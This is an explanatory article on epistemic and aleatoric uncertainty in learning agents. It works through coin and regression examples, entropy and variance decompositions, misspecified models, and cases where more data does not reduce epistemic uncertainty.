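# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Learning Agents, and When More Data Stops Helping

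## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and why does a learner need to tell them apart?

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are two reasons why a learner may be unable to predict what will happen next. A learner here is anything that turns data into predictions, such as a person, a statistical model or a neural network. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing how outcomes arise, and it would vanish if the learner knew the true process. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows that process, because the inputs the learner observes do not fully determine the outcome. The names come from the Greek for knowledge and the Latin for dice.

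Suppose two forecasters start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One watches 1,000 flips, of which 500 come up heads, and the other sees none. Both give the next flip a 50% chance of heads. After they see it land heads, the experienced forecaster raises the chance of heads on the following flip to 50.05%, and the newcomer raises it to 67%. Although their forecasts had been identical, the newcomer learned much more from the extra flip.

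Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare the coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might again say 50-50, but they could look the word up in a dictionary, which they can't do for the result of a coin flip. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the learner observes. If the learner has only one measurement of each object, two classes may overlap, so that even the best predictor sometimes errs. A second measurement may separate the classes completely, and the uncertainty that was aleatoric with one measurement is then gone.

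### Measuring the two parts

A prediction assigns a probability to each possible outcome for a given input, and a loss scores that prediction against the outcome that occurs. The usual loss for probabilities is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Entropy is the average log loss a forecaster should expect if its own probabilities are correct. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For a 50-50 forecast, it is about 0.693 nats with natural logarithms, or 1 bit with logarithms to base 2.

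A learner usually considers several candidate models. For the coin, each possible bias is a model. The posterior is the probability the learner assigns to each model after seeing the data. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying each model's earlier probability by the probability of the data under that model, then rescaling so the results sum to one. To predict, the learner averages the models' predictions, weighting each by its model's posterior probability.

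This averaging hides the difference between the two forecasters. Mutual information recovers it. The mutual information between two quantities is how much learning one of them should reduce the entropy of the other, on average. Take the outcome Y and the model M, for some fixed input. Learning which model is right would lower the entropy of the outcome from that of the averaged prediction to that of the right model's own prediction. Averaging over the posterior and rearranging gives the standard identity:

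**H(Y) = E[H(Y | M)] + I(Y; M)**

The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual models' predictions plus the mutual information between outcome and model. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) call these three quantities total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. The average entropy is called aleatoric because any entropy that remains once a single model is fixed is randomness in the outcome under that model. The mutual information can only come from disagreement between models, so it is called epistemic.

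The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of models with any weights, even bad models with badly chosen weights. The fact that it holds therefore doesn't show that its terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Because mutual information is symmetric, the epistemic term is also the amount by which seeing the next outcome should reduce the learner's entropy about which model is right. Depeweg and colleagues reach the same formula by asking which input a learner should request a label for next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) traces the formula to Lindley's 1956 work on experimental design and MacKay's 1992 work on active learning.

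For numerical outcomes there is a matching identity in terms of variance, the law of total variance:

**Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])**

The aleatoric part is the average of the models' own variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their mean predictions, which measures how far apart those predictions are. The loss function determines whether to use entropy or variance. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as a learner's expected loss when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. Under squared loss, the best guess is the mean, so the expected loss is the variance. Under log loss, the best a learner can do is report its actual probabilities, so the expected loss is the entropy.

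### Two models and one bit

A learner might have just two equally probable models of a yes-or-no outcome. If both models assign "yes" a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model instead assigns 0.1 and the other 0.9, the averaged prediction and total uncertainty are unchanged, but each model's entropy is only 0.469 bits. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.469 bits, and the remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic. The same calculation applies to the two coin forecasters.

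| Learner | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, both at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two models, at 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Coin forecaster, no flips | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Coin forecaster, 1,000 flips | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.2498 | 0.0002 |

Suppose the learner with models at 0.1 and 0.9 sees one outcome, a "yes". Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 0.9 model from one half to 0.9. The learner's entropy about which model is right falls from 1 bit to 0.469, a drop of 0.531 bits, which equals the initial epistemic term. Its prediction rises to 0.82, and the entropy of that prediction, which is the total uncertainty, is 0.680 bits. If one of the two models is true, further outcomes will bring the total down towards 0.469 bits, but not below it.

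The variance columns put these learners in the same order but divide the total differently. In the 0.1-and-0.9 case, epistemic uncertainty makes up 53% of the entropy but 64% of the variance. So the epistemic share of a learner's uncertainty is defined only for a given loss.

A learner that commits to a single model always gets zero for the epistemic term, regardless of what data it has seen. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, point this out for ordinary classifiers. The term measures disagreement between models, and with only one model there can be no disagreement, so the zero doesn't show that the learner knows anything. To get a meaningful value, the learner needs a spread of models. With large neural networks it can only approximate that spread, for instance by training several networks separately.

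### Why the difference matters

A learner can often decline to answer, wait, or get more information, and these options are more useful when its uncertainty is epistemic than when it is aleatoric. *Reliable Classification* (Senge, Bösner and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a doctor who realises that she is unsure of a diagnosis because she knows too little about the disease. She can consult the literature or ask a colleague before deciding. If she had known all there was to know and still been unsure, the delay would not have helped. The distinction arguably doesn't matter to a learner that must bet now on a single coin flip, since it should bet the same way whether its 50% comes from long experience or from none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often use this argument to defend working with a single averaged probability, and they reply that many decisions aren't like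 that.

The argument also fails when the bet covers more than one flip. For someone who knows the coin is fair, the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, but for the newcomer it is 1 in 11, because the coin might be heavily biased towards heads. The newcomer can't treat the flips as independent, since they all share the same unknown bias. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who misjudges the character of the uncertainty may overlook the dependence. For example, if all the beams in a structure share an unknown flaw, an engineer who calculates each beam's risk of failure separately will greatly underestimate the chance that several fail together.

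Depeweg and colleagues tested whether separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps a learner choose its data. In one task, the noise varied across the input range and the 750 starting examples fell mostly in three clusters. Total uncertainty failed to identify the informative inputs, while epistemic uncertainty was highest where examples were scarce. They then let a small neural network request new labels for 150 rounds, guided by either its epistemic or its total uncertainty, and scored it by the average log-probability it gave to unseen outcomes (higher is better). Over five repetitions, the epistemic rule scored −1.79 and the total rule −1.92. On a simulated control problem with more complicated noise, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On a third task, the two rules scored about the same, at −2.04 and −2.06, because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together. These are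 toy problems, but they isolate the mechanism well. A learner guided by total uncertainty uses some of its label requests on inputs that are merely noisy.

### From risk analysis to machine learning

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is older than its use in machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) connects it to two long-standing ideas of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. The paper cites Hora (1996) and work by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for the proposal that total uncertainty divides into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

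Risk analysts needed this distinction to assess the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for nuclear waste in New Mexico. Regulators required an assessment of its safety over 10,000 years. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* (Helton, Martell and Tierney, 2000) describes how the analysts separated uncertainty about which disruptions might strike the site by chance in that time from uncertainty about the correct values of many inputs to their calculations. More fieldwork could reduce the uncertainty about the inputs, but not about which disruptions would occur.

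Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it "by gathering more data or by refining models", and aleatory (the engineers' spelling of aleatoric) if the modeller foresees no such way. By this definition, the label depends partly on who is doing the modelling and what they can do next.

Senge and colleagues brought the distinction into machine learning with a classifier they tested on records of patients with chest pain. Their method, which does not use entropy, rates a class as plausible to the extent that some model both fits the data well and gives that class a high probability. Epistemic uncertainty is the degree to which both classes are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is the degree to which neither is. On these formulas, the coin forecaster with no flips scores 1 for epistemic uncertainty and 0 for aleatoric, while the forecaster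 with 1,000 flips scores about 0.07 and 0.93. The entropy identity, by contrast, counts nearly three quarters of the first forecaster's uncertainty as aleatoric, even though that forecaster knows nothing about the coin. The older measure seems closer here to the ordinary meaning of ignorance, but the entropy version became more widely used.

Deep learning did much to spread the distinction. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained networks to label the parts of a street scene or to judge distance from a single photograph. The networks' aleatoric uncertainty was high at the edges of objects, on reflective surfaces and for things far away, where the image is ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty was high for objects that were rare in the training set, such as people in a collection of indoor depth images. By 2024, according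 to ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, researchers in computer science, statistics and mathematics were posting nearly one preprint a day that used the terms in its title or abstract.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen allowed two ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty, more data and better models, but some later definitions leave out better models. Kendall and Gal define it as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data", and Depeweg and colleagues likewise mention only collecting more data. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing how physicists and machine-learning researchers use the terms, still describes epistemic uncertainty in machine learning as doubt about a model's parameters that a larger training set would reduce.

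The narrower definition is attractive because the epistemic part should show how much more data can help. A learner could compute that part from its posterior, keep collecting data while it is large, and stop when it nears zero. People who take measurements already make a rough version of this judgement. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a textbook chapter for engineers, describes a surveyor who has measured a river's width at five points. More measurements would reduce the uncertainty, but at some point it makes more sense to stop measuring and describe what remains with a probability distribution.

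Critics dispute that "epistemic" and "reducible by more data" are the same property. Even in the simplest case, more data reduces total uncertainty only on average. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the epistemic term is the learner's estimate of how far its uncertainty will fall, and that this estimate can be badly off when the learner has little data. The newcomer's 0.279 bits is an average over every coin the newcomer can imagine. If the actual coin is fair, then after a thousand flips the forecast will be close to 50% and the total uncertainty will still be close to its initial 1 bit.

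## How should each kind of uncertainty change as data accumulate?

In the ideal case, a learner updates by Bayes' rule and has the true process among its candidate models. More data should then drive its epistemic uncertainty towards zero and leave the true aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. The learner has only an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, though, and that estimate changes as data come in.

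### The coin's learning curve

The newcomer to the coin, who starts with every bias equally likely, has 0.693 nats of total uncertainty before any flip, of which exactly 0.5 is aleatoric and 0.193 epistemic. The 0.5 is an estimate about a coin the newcomer has never seen. It is the average entropy of a flip across all possible biases, which ranges from 0.693 nats for a fair coin to zero for a two-headed one. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that a learner this ignorant should count all of its uncertainty as epistemic, and concludes that mutual information measures conflict between models more than it measures ignorance.

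After n flips, of which h were heads, the newcomer's predicted chance of heads is m = (h + 1)/(n + 2). The posterior variance of the coin's bias is

**m(1 − m)/(n + 3)**

This is also the epistemic part of the variance. When the posterior is narrow, the epistemic term in nats is close to this variance divided by 2m(1 − m). The m(1 − m) cancels, leaving 1/(2(n + 3)), or roughly 1/(2n). So the epistemic term eventually falls at the same rate for every coin that can land both ways.

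Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a general version for classifiers. If the true model is among the candidates, and the models are smooth and distinguishable from one another by data, the epistemic term approaches

**(1/2n) × Σ σₖ²/pₖ**

Here pₖ is the true probability of class k, and σₖ²/n is approximately the variance of the learner's estimate of that probability. For a coin, σₖ² is p(1 − p) for both classes, so the sum is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/(2n). Because the formula divides by pₖ, the same posterior standard deviation gives more epistemic uncertainty when the outcome is nearly certain. A standard deviation of two percentage points gives about 0.0008 nats around a 50% chance and about 0.0022 nats around a 90% chance.

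The table below shows how the newcomer's uncertainty changes with a fair coin and with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, assuming that heads come up in exactly the true proportion.

| Flips | Fair coin: aleatoric estimate (nats) | Fair coin: epistemic (nats) | 90% coin: aleatoric estimate (nats) | 90% coin: epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.653 | 0.040 | 0.412 | 0.038 |
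| 100 | 0.688 | 0.0049 | 0.337 | 0.0048 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 0.326 | 0.0005 |
| True value | 0.693 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |

The epistemic columns are almost identical. The aleatoric estimates start at the same value, then rise towards 0.693 for the fair coin and fall towards 0.325 for the biased one, although each coin's actual randomness stays the same.

The newcomer can't tell in advance whether the aleatoric estimate will rise or fall. After one flip it is still exactly 0.5, whichever side came up. After two flips it is 0.458 if they matched and 0.583 if they differed. The newcomer assigns these outcomes probabilities of two thirds and one third, so the expected estimate is again 0.5. At every later stage, too, the learner expects the aleatoric estimate to stay the same on average. Any fall it expects in total uncertainty is therefore a fall in the epistemic part.

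The epistemic term can be read as a forecast of how far total uncertainty will fall. The learner knows its total uncertainty exactly, so on this reading any error in the aleatoric estimate produces an equal and opposite error in the epistemic term. The newcomer's initial forecast of 0.193 nats is too high for the fair coin and too low for the biased one, for which total uncertainty eventually falls by 0.368 nats. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* measured this error in simulations of a fair coin after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 flips, repeating each 50 times, and found that it faded as flips accumulated. The epistemic term was a better estimate of how much the learner would learn about the coin's bias from the next flip than of the eventual fall in total uncertainty.

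When physicists estimate the rate of a random process, such as radioactive decay, the error bar on the rate shrinks as they count more events, but the randomness of each event stays the same. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) classifies the uncertainty in the rate as epistemic because it concerns the rate's value, although some call it aleatoric because it comes from random counts.

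The aleatoric estimate should also settle on the true value in problems other than coin flips. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves that, for models that predict a whole distribution over numerical outcomes, the mutual information goes to zero and the aleatoric estimate converges to the true entropy. The proof assumes, among other things, unlimited data.

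### More parameters need more data

A coin has one unknown number. Linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise of variance s, has d of them. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. After n examples, the posterior variance of each weight is about s/n. A prediction uses all d weights, and their separate contributions to its variance add up, so the epistemic variance averages about

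**s · d/n**

This approximation follows from an exact formula that Xu and Raginsky (2020) derive in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* for regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. With d = 10, the epistemic variance is about 0.1s after 100 examples and 0.01s after 1,000, so total variance falls from about 1.1s to 1.01s. The extra 900 examples cut the expected squared error by about 8%, and further data could cut it by at most another 1%.

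The results are similar under log loss. The epistemic term is about 0.048 nats after 100 examples and 0.005 after 1,000, close to d/(2n) in both cases. Setting d = 1 gives the coin's rate, 1/(2n).

These are averages over inputs. Epistemic variance is larger for an unusual input, far from the examples, because the prediction multiplies the remaining uncertainty about the weights by larger numbers. The rates also depend on the conditions of the theorems, which large neural networks generally don't meet, so how fast their uncertainty falls has to be measured.

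### The best any learner could do

Xu and Raginsky put both examples into a general framework by comparing two expected losses. The first is the lowest loss that any method could reach from n examples. The second is the lowest loss that a predictor could reach if it knew the true model. This second loss is the aleatoric floor, since no predictor given the same inputs can do better on average. They call the difference the minimum excess risk, which is the loss above this floor that remains when a learner makes the best possible use of its data. Both losses are averages over true models drawn from the learner's prior and over the datasets those models would generate.

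The minimum excess risk is the gap between the lowest risk achievable with n examples and the lowest risk achievable when the true model is known. It can't rise as n grows, because a method given one more example could always ignore it, and the risk when the true model is known doesn't depend on n. It also can't be negative, because a predictor that knew the true model could generate artificial data from it and apply the learner's method to that data.

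Under log loss, the minimum excess risk equals the expected mutual information between the outcome and the model. The learner's lowest expected loss is the entropy of its averaged prediction, and the floor is the entropy that remains once the model is fixed. Subtracting the floor from the lowest expected loss gives the epistemic term, averaged over datasets. For a learner with the right prior, disagreement between its models is therefore the expected loss it would save if it knew the true model.

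The same result explains the decay rate. The total information that n outcomes carry about the model is the sum of what each one adds. On average, each outcome adds no more than the one before, so the latest adds at most 1/n of the total. For smooth models with d parameters, the total grows as (d/2) ln n, so each new outcome adds about d/(2n). The newcomer's first 1,000 flips carry about 3 nats of information about the coin's bias, and the next 999,000 add about 3.5 more.

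Xu and Raginsky also use mutual information to bound the minimum excess risk for other losses. For squared loss with bounded outcomes, the risk falls at least as fast as d/n. For the zero-one loss, which counts only whether a guess was right, their general bound falls only as the square root of d/n. It improves to d/n when the inputs fully determine a yes-or-no outcome, where d is now the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the candidate models can produce. These are upper limits on what remains to be learned, and Xu and Raginsky left open how low the excess risk could go. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) later derived lower bounds that shrink at the same d/n rate in the cases it analyses, so no algorithm can beat that rate in those cases.

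A learner can have low excess risk without knowing the true model. Xu and Raginsky describe a problem in which the model affects how large an outcome is likely to be, but random noise makes the average outcome zero. The best guess under squared loss is then zero for every model, so the minimum excess risk is zero before the learner has seen any examples, even though the learner knows nothing about which model is right. Under log loss, the minimum excess risk would be positive, because a forecaster who knew the model could give better probabilities for large and small outcomes.

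Under the theorem, the excess risk can't rise as data accumulate, but it need not reach zero. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs problems in which the expected epistemic term stays flat however much data of the same kind arrives, and others in which it rises when Xu and Raginsky's assumptions don't hold.

### Why a surprise can raise epistemic uncertainty

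Epistemic uncertainty falls on average over what the learner might see next, but a single observation can raise it. Suppose the newcomer has flipped a coin 100 times and seen only heads. The posterior standard deviation of the coin's bias is 0.97 percentage points. Another head would lower it to 0.96, but a tail would raise it to 1.35. The newcomer gives the tail a chance of only 1 in 102, so the expected posterior variance still falls, by about 1%.

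By the law of total variance, the current variance of an agent's beliefs equals the variance expected after an observation plus the variance of the updated mean. That last term can't be negative, so the variance must fall or stay level on average, although a particular observation may raise it.

The rise is much larger when a surprising outcome supports a model that the learner had almost ruled out. The earlier learner, whose two models give "yes" a probability of 0.1 and 0.9, is 98.8% sure of the second model after two yeses, and its epistemic uncertainty is 0.021 nats. If the next outcome is a "no", its confidence drops to 90% and its epistemic uncertainty rises sevenfold, to 0.146 nats. This happens without any loss of information, because the learner's earlier confidence rested on two observations and the third favors the first model.

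*Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) analyses a learner that tracks a hidden quantity and considers three explanations for each observation: the quantity jumped to a new value, the observation is an ordinary noisy reading, or it is an outlier to ignore. None of these explanations would raise the learner's variance by itself. A jump sets it to zero, because the learner takes the observation as the new value. An ordinary reading lowers it, and an outlier leaves it unchanged. But the learner doesn't know which explanation is right, and the explanations imply different values, so the variance between those values adds to the total. For example, suppose the learner's estimate is 0 with a variance of 1, and it observes 10. If it thinks a jump and an outlier are equally likely, its variance becomes 25.5, 25 of which comes from the disagreement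 between the two explanations.

Some learners never react this way. *BAM* (2022), a paper on learners that choose which past data to remember, works through the case of estimating an average from readings with Gaussian noise of known variance. The posterior variance depends only on the number of readings, not their values. If the noise and the prior both have a variance of 1, the posterior variance after ten readings is 1/11, whether they all agree or the tenth is fifty standard deviations from the rest. In linear regression with known noise, the posterior variance depends on the inputs but not on the outcomes. The decline in epistemic uncertainty is therefore predictable, but the learner's reported uncertainty can't respond to evidence that its assumptions are wrong.

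### Certain and wrong

Everything so far assumes that the true process is among the learner's candidate models. If it isn't, the posterior usually still narrows, but around a wrong model. *DEUP* (2021), which proposes a different way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, explains that the learner's predictions converge on those of the candidate closest to the truth, though even that candidate may be far from it. Closeness here is measured by the extra log loss from using the candidate in place of the true process.

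*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example with a coin. The learner allows only two possible chances of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, and starts with equal confidence in each. The coin is fair, so both models are equally bad. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. In 100 flips, the two counts differ by at least four about 76% of the time, which makes the learner more than 99.6% sure of one model.

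The data made this learner's predictions worse. Its averaged prediction was initially 50%, which was correct, and its expected loss was 0.693 nats, the aleatoric floor. Once it assigns nearly all its probability to either model, its epistemic term is close to zero and it reports a total uncertainty of 0.500 nats, but its actual expected loss is 0.916 nats. More flips may change which model it favors, but they won't bring it back to a 50% forecast for long. A learner that allowed every bias between 0.2 and 0.8 would have avoided this problem because its candidates would have included the true one.

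*Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD* (2024) argues that neither a good prior nor a more cautious form of Bayesian updating is enough to prevent overconfidence when the model is wrong. The influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, and nearly all existing methods for making Bayesian inference robust still settle on a single best-fitting parameter value. If the model is deterministic, such as a set of equations describing a physical system, its predictions then become arbitrarily confident even though the model is wrong.

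The error can also end up in the aleatoric estimate. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with no noise, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If a learner fits only straight lines, its best fit is a flat line at a height of one third. If it also estimates the noise from the data, it will treat its prediction errors as noise with a variance of about 0.089. After 1,000 examples, its epistemic variance is only about 0.0002, so it attributes nearly all its uncertainty to chance, even though a learner that also considered curves could predict y perfectly.

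The two terms can't reveal this error, because the learner computes both from its own models. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) scores the true distribution on outcomes generated by the learner's model. The expected score splits into the average entropy of the models' predictions, the disagreement between them, and the distance between the learner's prediction and the true distribution. The learner can compute the first two without real outcomes, but the third generally requires knowledge of the true process, which the learner doesn't have. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) treats mutual information as a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only when the prior and the models are well specified.

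The obvious remedy for error from a wrong model class is a larger class. Haußmann and colleagues count this error as epistemic, since it comes from ignorance, but note that unlimited data won't remove it unless the class changes. As Shaker and Hüllermeier point out, a larger class leaves the learner with more to find out and so requires more data. In the example of the curve, one extra parameter removes the whole error, so little extra data is needed. With a handful of noisy examples and thousands of possible extra parameters, the narrower class may well predict better, even though it is wrong.

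*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes keeping the model class but changing the updating rule, so that the learner looks for the mixture of models that predicts best. If one model is true, the learner's confidence concentrates on it, as with Bayes' rule. If none is, the learner can remain divided between several models however much data it sees. For the learner that allows only 0.2 and 0.8, the best mixture weights the two models equally, which preserves the correct forecast of 50%.

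## Can uncertainty be epistemic and still not shrink with more data?

A learner can have the true process among its models, update by Bayes' rule, and still keep all of its epistemic uncertainty no matter how much data it collects. This happens when the available data carry no information about what the learner doesn't know. To see why, it helps to start with a case where a new measurement turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty.

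### It depends on what the learner measures

Suppose half the parts a factory makes fail, and an inspector records only their weight, which has no bearing on failure. All 0.693 nats of uncertainty about whether the next part will fail are aleatoric, because even the best forecast based on weight is 50%. The inspector then starts recording which of two equally common alloys each part contains. Parts made of one alloy always fail and parts made of the other never do, but the inspector doesn't yet know which is which. The forecast for the next part is still 50% and the total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats, but all of it is now epistemic, because someone who knew which alloy fails would predict every part correctly. Testing a single part of known alloy would remove all of this uncertainty.

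*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, describes adding such a measurement as reformulating the prediction problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which looks random until someone knows the coin's full physical state. It concludes that the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are unambiguous only within one model of analysis.

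*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining the analysis, "not a property of the world". It also adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the chosen variables, categories and models are adequate.

Haußmann and colleagues think this view has limits in fundamental physics. Physical law makes the moment of an atom's decay random, so no richer model could predict it. They conclude that "aleatoric" covers both randomness that a richer model could explain and randomness built into the theory itself. Even the first kind is less arbitrary than *The frame problem in quantitative practice* suggests. The inspector chooses what to record, but given that choice, the factory determines the aleatoric floor. For example, nobody who knows only a part's weight can do better than 50%.

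### A problem that more data never solves

The inspector can't tell which alloy is bad from the old records, because they list results without alloys and half the parts would have failed whichever alloy was bad. Young turns this into a minimal formal problem with two inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At input 0, every label is a fair coin flip, whatever J is. At input 1, the label equals J. All the training examples come from input 0, and the learner has to predict the label at input 1.

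Any set of training labels is equally probable under J = 0 and J = 1, so by Bayes' rule both values keep their prior probability of one half. The averaged prediction is 50%, which gives a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats. Each model assigns probability 1 to the label it predicts, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is the full 0.693. A million training examples would not change these numbers, but one label from input 1 would reveal J and remove all the uncertainty.

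This brings mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, into conflict with a popular definition. By this measure, all 0.693 nats are epistemic. In Kendall and Gal's version of the definition, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that enough data would explain away. No amount of training data explains this uncertainty away, so by the definition it isn't epistemic. If there are only two kinds, it must be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. Earlier critics had already separated the source of uncertainty from its reducibility, as Young acknowledges, but the proof is new.

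The result doesn't depend on the labels being free of noise. Suppose the label at input 1 is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9, depending on J. The learner then has the same two models as the earlier yes-or-no example, with 0.368 nats (0.531 bits) of epistemic uncertainty, and examples from input 0 never change that. Labels from input 1 reduce it quickly. On average it falls to 0.146 nats after one such label and 0.083 after two. Young proves that after k labels it is at most

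**(2√(ε(1 − ε)))ᵏ**

where ε is the noise rate, here 0.1. After ten labels, the bound is 0.006 nats.

The epistemic term stays constant only if the training data never include input 1. If one example in 10,000 has input 1, the term eventually reaches zero, but the learner needs 10,000 examples, on average, to get one informative label. By Young's lower bound, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty, 0.092 nats, remains after 7,800 examples. A learner with only a few thousand examples is therefore not much better off than one whose data never include input 1.

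Young proposes dividing uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different data source would remove. The boundary between the two epistemic parts is the lowest value that the expected epistemic term could reach with unlimited data of the same kind. More of the same data can remove anything above that value, and the third part is whatever a different source could remove below it. The table applies this division to the newcomer's coin and to three versions of the hidden-bit problem, with all values in nats.

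| Problem | Aleatoric | Removable by more of the same data | Removable only by a different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's coin, before any flips | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Hidden bit, no noise | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Hidden bit, 10% noise | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Hidden bit, 10% noise, 1 example in 10,000 from input 1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the division, which assumes unlimited data and so counts uncertainty as removable by more of the same data even if that would take tens of thousands of examples. The three parts also may not add up to the total. If nobody could ever obtain a label at input 1, the 0.693 nats of uncertainty in the noiseless problem would belong to none of the parts, because this uncertainty is not aleatoric and no permitted data source could remove it.

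### What one more observation is worth

Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation Z reduces the epistemic term, on average, when the learner wants to predict an outcome Y:

**reduction = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)**

Both terms are conditional on the data collected so far. The first is how much Z reveals about J, and the second is how much Z would still reveal about J to someone who already knew the outcome Y. The formula follows from adding up what Y and Z together reveal about J in two orders, Y first and Z first, and setting the two sums equal.

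The second term subtracts information that is irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose J consists of two independent fair bits, and the outcome equals the first. An observation that reveals the second bit provides 0.693 nats of information about J. It would provide just as much to someone who already knew the outcome, so its value is zero. A learner that chose observations only by how much they reveal about J might waste effort on this one.

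The value can also be negative. Suppose a coin has landed under a cup, a separate card shows J, and the learner can see neither. A sensor reports only whether the two match (equivalently, their XOR). Before the report, knowing the card wouldn't help predict the coin, so the epistemic term is zero. After the report, anyone who knew the card would also know the coin, so the term is 0.693 nats. The report has turned aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic, as the inspector's record of the alloy did, but it hasn't made the learner's prediction worse, because the total is 0.693 nats both before and after.

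Young finds a milder increase in a problem closer to ordinary regression. The learner considers two Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth curves. The two processes are identical between −3 and 3, where all the training inputs lie, but beyond that range one tends to produce larger swings. The expected epistemic term for a prediction at input 4 rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 training examples to 0.01446 with 32. It rose every time Young increased the number of examples, in ten runs of 2,000 simulated datasets each.

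The training examples alone can't show which process is right, so the first term of the formula is zero. The second term is positive because if someone already knew that the outcome at 4 was large, a reading at 2.9 would help them judge whether the curve was already high there or the process allows larger swings. At input 8, the training readings are almost unrelated to the outcome, and the term stayed at 0.1155 nats.

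Measured epistemic uncertainty at input 4 does rise, by 0.003 nats, but the learner's predictions still improve. J indicates only which process is right, so the formula counts the learner's ignorance of the curve itself as aleatoric, even though someone who knew the true curve wouldn't have that uncertainty. The aleatoric term falls as readings accumulate. Since total uncertainty can't rise on average here, that fall must outweigh the rise in the epistemic term.

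Young uses this behaviour to build a statistical test. If the training data can't distinguish the candidate models, the expected epistemic term can't fall as data accumulate, so a clear fall shows that the data can distinguish them. The test estimates the term at two dataset sizes and checks whether it falls by more than a margin for sampling error. Young compared 2 examples with 24 for predictions at input 8, using 8,000 simulated datasets of each size, which gave a margin of 0.021 nats. The test detected no fall in ten trials with the two indistinguishable processes. It detected a fall in all ten trials with processes that the training data could distinguish, where the average fall was 0.036 nats.

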